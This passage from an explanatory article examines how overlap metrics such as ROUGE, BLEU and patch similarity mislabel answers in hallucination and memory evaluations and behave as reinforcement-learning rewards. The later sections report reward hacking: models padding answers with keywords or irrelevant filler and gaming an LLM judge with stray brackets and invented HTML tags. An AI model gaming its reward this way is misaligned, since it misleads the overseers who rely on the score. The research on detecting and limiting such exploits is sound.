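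ROUGE can rank answers this well and still label them badly because 0.3 is often the wrong cut-off. The 12-word answer about *Pride and Prejudice* scores 0.15 and "1815" scores 0, so any threshold between the two would label both correctly. The best threshold depends on how wordy the model is, and Santilli and colleagues found that it also varies between tasks.

One remedy is to require a ROUGE-L recall of 1, so that an answer counts as correct only if it contains every word of the reference in order. Extra words don't lower recall. Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers, and this rule agreed with the human labels better than the usual ROUGE thresholds did, but less well than LLM judges. However, the rule also accepts an answer that lists several guesses, such as "1811, 1812 or 1813", if one of them matches the reference.

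No threshold can separate right from wrong answers when the error is in the decisive word. In an example from Janiak and colleagues, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes". This wrong answer scores 0.5, far above the long correct answer about *Pride and Prejudice*, so any threshold that accepts the correct answer also accepts the wrong one.

Another remedy is to make the answers resemble the references. Without examples in the prompt, the average AUROC of eRank on Llama's answers was 0.765 with ROUGE's labels and 0.638 with the judge's. Adding five examples of short answers narrowed the gap, to 0.707 and 0.678. For Mistral, the gap often remained large even with the examples. On NQ-Open, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.804 with ROUGE's labels and 0.632 with the judge's.

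Part of Llama's improvement may come from refusals rather than format. With the examples, it refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, up from 139, and a refusal normally counts as false under both kinds of label.

### Later studies of length and labels

A researcher who can choose the labels can also make a detector look better. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured this effect for 14 detectors by picking the most flattering label for each. Perplexity ranked among the top three in 12.5% of comparisons when they averaged over several LLM judges, and in 44.4% when they picked its most favourable label. They recommend averaging over judges and adding tasks with an exact test of correctness, such as coding.

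Some newer papers control for length. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matches correct and false answers by length before comparing detectors. After matching, length alone has an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares each detector with a plain token count and repeats the test within five length groups. It could not compare length groups on two other datasets because too many answers reached the 256-token limit, including 99% of one model's answers on one of them.

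An LLM judge's errors can also correlate with the length of the text it judges. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), this correlation was weak, at 0.17.

Papers on detectors have only partly moved away from ROUGE. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L is at least 0.5 on four question sets, but also reports results with labels based on sentence embeddings. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) instead uses AlignScore, a model trained to check factual consistency, whose labels were among the closest to human judgment in the study by Santilli and colleagues.

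### Overlap scores for an agent's memory

An agent that works with someone for months needs to retrieve facts about earlier conversations from a memory outside the model. Evaluators often test these memory systems on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. They score the answers with an LLM judge, F1 over single words (the same calculation as ROUGE-1) and BLEU-1 (BLEU over single words only). *Mem++* (2026), *Cognis* (2026) and *ENGRAM* (2025) report all three.

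F1 can score a wrong answer above a correct one, as two examples from this literature show. *ENGRAM* contrasts "Fiona was born in March" with "Fiona is born in February", which have an F1 of 0.6 despite the wrong month. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) stops using F1 because of cases like a question about pets, where the reference is "Two cats and a dog" and the agent also gives the animals' names. That correct answer has an F1 of 0.56, which is lower than 0.6 but not especially low.

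*REMem* (2026) compares the scores with human verdicts on 100 LoCoMo answers. The correlation was 0.417 for BLEU-1, 0.551 for F1 and 0.827 for the LLM judge. The judge disagreed with the human verdict on seven answers, accepting five that had incomplete lists or mistakes about time and rejecting two correct paraphrases.

Wordy answers can hide differences between memory systems. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gave the same model the full conversations and changed only the answering prompt. F1 was 18.7 with the first prompt, 36.1 with the second, and 52.9 with a prompt for terse answers. To reduce this effect, *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) shortens every system's answers the same way before computing F1 and BLEU-1. It uses an LLM judge only as a secondary measure, because the verdicts depend on the judge's model and prompt.

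Overlap still ranks whole memory systems fairly well. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems by F1 and by an LLM judge with three prompts. The F1 and judge rankings differ only where neighbouring systems swap places, and their rank correlation is at least 0.89 for every prompt, although the paper describes a significant disconnect. One swap involves a large difference in scores. AMem had an F1 of 0.116 against 0.268 for SimpleMem, but with the first prompt the judge gave AMem 0.480 and SimpleMem 0.294.

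The judge's prompt also affected which system won. MAGMA, which some of the same researchers built, and its rival Nemori each came first when the judge used the prompt from that system's developers. Nemori's developers told the judge to be generous, and their prompt raised Nemori's score from 0.602 to 0.781.

Overlap scores are especially risky when the facts that matter are only a few words long. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces private details with labelled placeholders before an agent's memory goes to the cloud, and the user's device then puts the original details back into the reply. If the device restored the wrong surname in "your appointment is with Dr Lee on Friday", BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L would both still be 0.875.

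## BLEU as a training reward

Researchers can also use an overlap score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a *reward* function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The strongest recent case for using overlap this way comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models with BLEU as the only reward. Some of these models followed instructions almost as well as models trained with a much more expensive reward.

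That more expensive reward is usually a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from many human choices between answers and scores new ones. BLEU needs only reference answers, which strong language models can now write cheaply.

### Agreement with users' preferences

Chang and colleagues first checked whether the answers people prefer get higher BLEU scores. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They left out ties, so a random guess would match the user's choice half the time. They scored both answers against references written by language models and counted how often the preferred answer scored higher.

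| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by a weak model (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The largest reward model leads BLEU by only 3.4 percentage points, or by 1.4 if its score is 75.6%, as the paper's introduction reports.

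The quality of the references mattered more than their number. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72%, while references from the weak model did worse than choosing the longer answer. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers, so most of their n-grams could not match either answer.

In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The better answer had a BLEU score of 0.18 and the worse one 0.10, partly because the better one contained the right figure, 6.1 billion. But the better answer also matched the reference's language labels, so we can't tell from this example how much the right figure contributed.

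In a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU agreed well with users' preferences on writing and code but poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because people can write equivalent mathematics in many ways. Even high agreement only shows that BLEU matches what users liked, which may include confident mistakes.

### Learning from a group of answers

Chang and colleagues trained their models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which works as follows:

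1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, eight in this study.
2. The reward function scores each answer. Here the score is its BLEU against the reference.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
4. It then changes the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

The third step produces an *advantage* for each answer. As *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) explains, this is how far the answer's reward lies from the group's mean, measured in standard deviations:

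$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{SD}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of the i-th answer and $G$ is the number of answers in the group.

GRPO compares each answer's score with the others in its group, which removes one of the main difficulties with overlap scores, choosing a cut-off. Suppose four answers have BLEU scores of 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.14. Almost any cut-off would reject all four. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, the same as if every score were five times as high. Low scores for freely worded answers do no harm as long as the better answers in the group score higher than the worse ones.

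Right answers don't have to score higher than wrong ones reliably for BLEU to work as a training reward. In an invented example, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and right answers average 0.12 while wrong ones average 0.10. A right answer then outscores a wrong one only 61% of the time, so BLEU is nearly useless for judging a single answer. But over 5,000 prompts with four right and four wrong answers each, the average difference of 0.02 is about 40 times its standard error. During training, the small updates from thousands of these groups add up, and the random errors mostly cancel.

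A less accurate reward can even train a model faster than a perfect one. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard problem fail. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gives them the same score, so the model learns nothing from them, while an overlap score may still favour the attempt that came closest. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this effect mathematically. They define a reward's accuracy as the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly, and its variance as how far apart it puts the answers that the model is likely to write. The time the model needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

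$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}$$

whatever the accuracy. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The theorem is about speed, however. Razin and colleagues also warn that a less accurate reward is more likely to push the model towards answers that score well without being better.

### BLEUBERI's results

The training prompts came from a pool of 50,000, most of them writing tasks. Chang and colleagues chose the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, and trained on each prompt once. They then averaged the results of four instruction-following benchmarks, all graded by an LLM judge (GPT-4.1 mini):

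| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | Not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitating the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitating the references, as many steps as with BLEU | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The Llama model had already learned from the 50,000 reference answers before the comparison, because it could barely handle chat prompts otherwise.

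The random rewards are an important control because earlier work found that they can improve some Qwen models at mathematics. Here they had little effect on the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gains with BLEU are real. But BLEU's advantage over plain imitation is doubtful. When imitation training ran for as many steps as BLEU training, it did better on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. Anyone who has the references for a BLEU reward could also train a model to imitate them.

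The choice of training prompts also affected the score. After training on only 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.3 if the prompts were the hardest, 40.7 if they were random and 33.4 if they were the easiest. Chang and colleagues write that BLEU improved the model in every case, but 33.4 is slightly below the model's score of 34.3 before this training.

A reward's agreement with users was a poor guide to how well it trained a model. With Gemini's references, BLEU agreed with users 69.5% of the time, yet the trained model scored 34.6, barely higher than before training. This may be because the references averaged 670 tokens while the training program cut answers off at 512, so the brevity penalty probably rewarded length above everything else. Combining BLEU with a reward model gave better agreement than either alone, but the model trained on the combination scored 43.9, compared with 45.3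 for BLEU alone.

### Whether the answers became more correct

Chang and colleagues tested factual accuracy with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. Its score combines the share of claims that the search supports with whether the answer contains enough supported claims:

| Question set | Imitation (one pass) | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
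| FreshQA (facts that change) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (history questions) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

This is encouraging, but according to a footnote in the paper, the test doesn't show whether an answer is right. In one printed example, the question was how old the world's oldest verified living person is. The BLEU-trained model named Kane Tanaka, gave a wrong date of birth, said she was still alive in October 2023 (she had died in 2022) and never stated an age. The checker still accepted at least 13 of the 19 claims, including that she had lived through World War I, which would give the answer a score of at least 0.81 out of 1 under the rules for FreshQA. The checker also accepted the claim that she had lived through the Great Depression, then rejected the same claim when it was repeated.

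A model can exploit such a test if the test is used as a reward. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that a reward based on the number of supported claims rose when answers contained true but irrelevant filler. Chang and colleagues did not train on VeriScore, so their training did not directly reward the model for exploiting it.

Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the BLEU-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B and one from the version trained with a reward model. One annotator rated the BLEU version's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. If the second annotator called more than six pairs a tie, that person preferred the reward model version more often. The annotators were co-authors who had not seen the models' answers before, and their agreement was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance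 and 1 is perfect). The comparison makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but it too measures preference.

A follow-up study provides a more direct test. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model on 10,000 open-ended prompts with several rewards, and also tested it on mathematics and programming:

| Reward | Open-ended tasks | MATH | HumanEval |
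|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.6 | 69.4 | 76.0 |
| Random | 12.6 | 68.3 | 76.6 |
| BLEU | 31.6 | 68.0 | 77.1 |
| Rubric checked by an LLM | 37.2 | 68.8 | 76.2 |
| Reward model | 37.3 | 68.8 | 76.5 |
| Keywords and style checks | 39.8 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

With the BLEU reward, the open-ended score nearly tripled, but the mathematics and programming scores hardly changed. The 1.1-point gain on HumanEval amounts to about two of its 164 problems. So a model can become much better at writing the kind of answer people want without becoming better at solving problems. The other rewards also made little difference to those two tests, and the training prompts did not focus on them, so the result doesn't show a weakness specific to BLEU.

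One of those five open-ended benchmarks, IFEval, uses programs rather than a judge's preferences to check requirements such as a word limit. The share of prompts on which the model met every requirement rose from 24.7% to 39.5% with BLEU as the reward, and to 28.3% with random rewards.

BLEU was nearly six points behind the reward model here, a much larger gap than in BLEUBERI. Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random, and the BLEUBERI experiments had already shown that BLEU does several points worse with random prompts than with hard ones. They also had an interest in the result, because they developed the method in the last row.

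### What a model can learn to exploit

Training on many prompts averages out random errors in the reward, but not systematic ones. If answers with some feature score higher on average than other answers to the same prompts, training makes that feature more common, whether or not it improves the answers. With BLEU, the feature could be a length similar to the reference answer's, or the reference's typical phrases or headings.

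Training on BLEU can reward a dangerous mistake, as with the server instruction from the hand-scored example. If a group contains the exact reference, the version with "newer" instead of "older", and the correct paraphrase, their BLEU scores are 1, 0.735 and 0, so their advantages are 1.00, 0.37 and −1.37. Training would make the instruction that deletes the recent backups more likely and the correct paraphrase less likely.

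An extra reference cannot lower the wrong instruction's score, but it can help in training because advantages are relative. If the differently worded reference raises the paraphrase's score to 0.476, the wrong instruction's advantage falls to about zero, which is still higher than the paraphrase's −1.22.

The problem can also shrink as training continues. Once the model words nearly all its answers like the reference, a group may contain only the "older" and "newer" versions, and the correct one always scores higher. The reference gets the highest possible BLEU score, so if the reference is correct, the best-scoring answer is too. But this helps only on prompts with references. On new prompts, the model relies on what it learned in general, which may be the meaning of the instructions or just the style of the references.

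When every attempt is correct, BLEU still ranks them by how closely their wording matches the reference, which keeps pushing the model towards the reference's phrasing. A reward based on tests would give every attempt the same score and leave the model unchanged.

After Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with BLEU as the reward, it began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", which it had rarely done before. They doubt that the model was exploiting BLEU, because the word appears in fewer than 1% of the references. When they trained the same model with a reward model instead, it began 70.6% of its answers with "Sure!". They attribute these openings to GRPO amplifying slight tendencies that the model already has, so not every strange result of training comes from a flaw in the reward.

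In the study by Jiang and colleagues, a model clearly exploited a simplified version of their reward. The full reward is, like BLEU, an overlap score, but it compares only keywords, which make up about 15% of the reference. A language model picks the important points and the keywords for each. Jiang and colleagues then score each point with the formula that Huang, Abbeel and colleagues used for household plans, with keywords instead of steps, and average the scores. When they simplified the formula to the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the answer, the model learned to write extremely long answers that mentioned as many keywords as possible. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score on open-ended tasks fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The full formula discourages this because it accounts for the order and repetition of keywords.

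Choosing keywords only partly fixes the problem that BLEU weights all words equally. If the keywords for the server instruction are "delete", "backup", "older", "thirty days" and "keep", the version with "newer" scores 4/5, while the correct paraphrase, which contains only "backup", scores 1/5.

### Rewarding a resemblance to sound reasoning

Some researchers reward the model's written reasoning for overlapping with a reference solution. *LambdaPO* (2026) gives the usual reward for a correct final answer and adds the ROUGE-L score between the reasoning and the reference. This is meant to distinguish an attempt that fails at the last step from nonsense.

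In the turf calculation, the chain that confused the perimeter with the area had a ROUGE-L score of 0.94, and the sound chain that counted rows had 0.24. Both ended in the right answer, so they get the same usual reward, and adding a ROUGE-L reward gives the faulty chain a higher total.

*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tried a similar reward for medical reasoning, based on the words the model's reasoning shared with a reference. The reward encouraged the model to mention the right medical terms but did not check whether the connections between them were valid. A reward based on paths through a database of medical facts worked better. Chang and colleagues had the model reason before answering and applied BLEU only to the answer. The average score fell from 45.3 to 38.6, although they also had to halve the batch size to save memory.

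### SWE-RL and similarity to a real patch

Overlap has also served as a reward for repairing software. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, wanted to train a model on real bugs, but running each project's tests would have been expensive, and many projects had no ready environment for it. They instead rewarded the model for writing a patch similar to the one that the project's developers had accepted:

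$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ 2M/T & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This similarity measure comes from SequenceMatcher, a standard Python tool, and is neither BLEU nor ROUGE. SequenceMatcher finds the longest stretch of text that both patches contain, then repeats the search on either side of it. $M$ is the number of characters it matches, and $T$ is the total number of characters in both patches.

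Like BLEU and ROUGE, the measure can score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. If the developers' fix is `if count >= limit:`, the wrong fix `if count <= limit:` scores 0.94, while the correct fix `if not count < limit:` scores 0.82. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from finding other solutions that work equally well.

The trained model solved 41.0% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, which checks patches by running tests. This was a strong result for a model of its size in early 2025, but the model wrote 500 patches for each issue and used tests to choose one. With 20 patches per issue, it solved 33.6%.

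A simpler comparison, in which each model received the right files and wrote a single patch, says more about the reward. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Model | Correct format | Issues solved | Solved, as a share of correctly formatted patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B before training | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| After imitation training | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| After training with the similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

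Most of the increase from 5.4% to 34.8% probably comes from learning the required format, because the share of correctly formatted patches that solved the issue did not rise. However, the original model may have used the right format mainly on easier issues. The comparison with imitation training is fairer, since both models nearly always used the right format. The model trained with the similarity reward solved 26 more of the 500 issues than the model trained by imitation.

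Answer format also explains much of the model's improvement on mathematics, which Wei and colleagues present as a sign of more general reasoning. Its score on MATH rose by 10.5 points under strict formatting rules, but by only 2.8 points when the grader also accepted another common format.

The partial credit was useful. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only patches identical to the developers' patch, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training, because real patches vary too much for exact matches to be common, and the model ended up worse at repairs.

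*Satori-SWE* (2025) tested the same kind of similarity reward on another model, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B that already wrote mostly valid code. The number of issues it solved, out of 500, hardly changed, rising from 137 to an average of 140.7. Training with a reward model instead raised it to 171, and using both rewards raised it to 179.3. The similarity reward mainly improved syntax, raising the number of syntactically correct patches from 427 to 478, while the reward model lowered it to 404. Similarity alone did little to help the model fix bugs and was most useful when combined with another reward.

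Several later projects have run code on a large scale during training. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), DeepSWE uses verified completion of the task as its only reward, and Qwen3-Coder's developers trained it in 20,000 parallel environments.

### Rubrics, judges and rules as rewards

For open-ended tasks, a common alternative is a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a language model decides whether each criterion is met. The reward is the share of the total weight that belongs to desired features that are present and undesired features that are absent. For the server instruction, an evaluator could give most of the weight to "deletes only backups older than thirty days". If the language model judges correctly, the version with "newer" would then score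 low and the paraphrase would score high.

That condition can fail during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics with a small LLM judge as the reward. The judge had the correct answers, but its scores rose sharply while the model's accuracy peaked early. The model had learned to raise its scores with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. BLEU would not have rewarded this, because such strings match nothing in a normal reference. The researchers prevented the worst of the reward hacking with two methods that limit how training changes the model.

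A rule can also be too narrow to serve as the only reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only for meeting requirements such as a maximum length made its answers worse by human standards. A poor summary could earn the full reward if it was short enough. Adding a reward model's score whenever an answer met the requirements solved most of the problem for one kind of model.

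A reward's error rate on a fixed test set is not enough to predict which of its mistakes a model will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied this for LLM judges. The best predictor combined how often the judge accepts a type of bad answer with how often the model writes it. It predicted the first loophole the model exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's error rate alone did so in only 6. Because models differ in which bad answers they write, the same reward can be safe for one model and harmful for another.

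Training a model on a score also makes that score less useful for evaluating the model. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, METEOR and several versions of ROUGE as rewards for answering questions about speech. Each reward produced the best result on its own metric, usually at the expense of the others. The same effect may have influenced a study of Tibetan–Chinese translation, *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026). A reward based on embeddings beat BLEU in that study, but the researchers measured success by semantic similarity, which is close to what that reward trained the model to increase.
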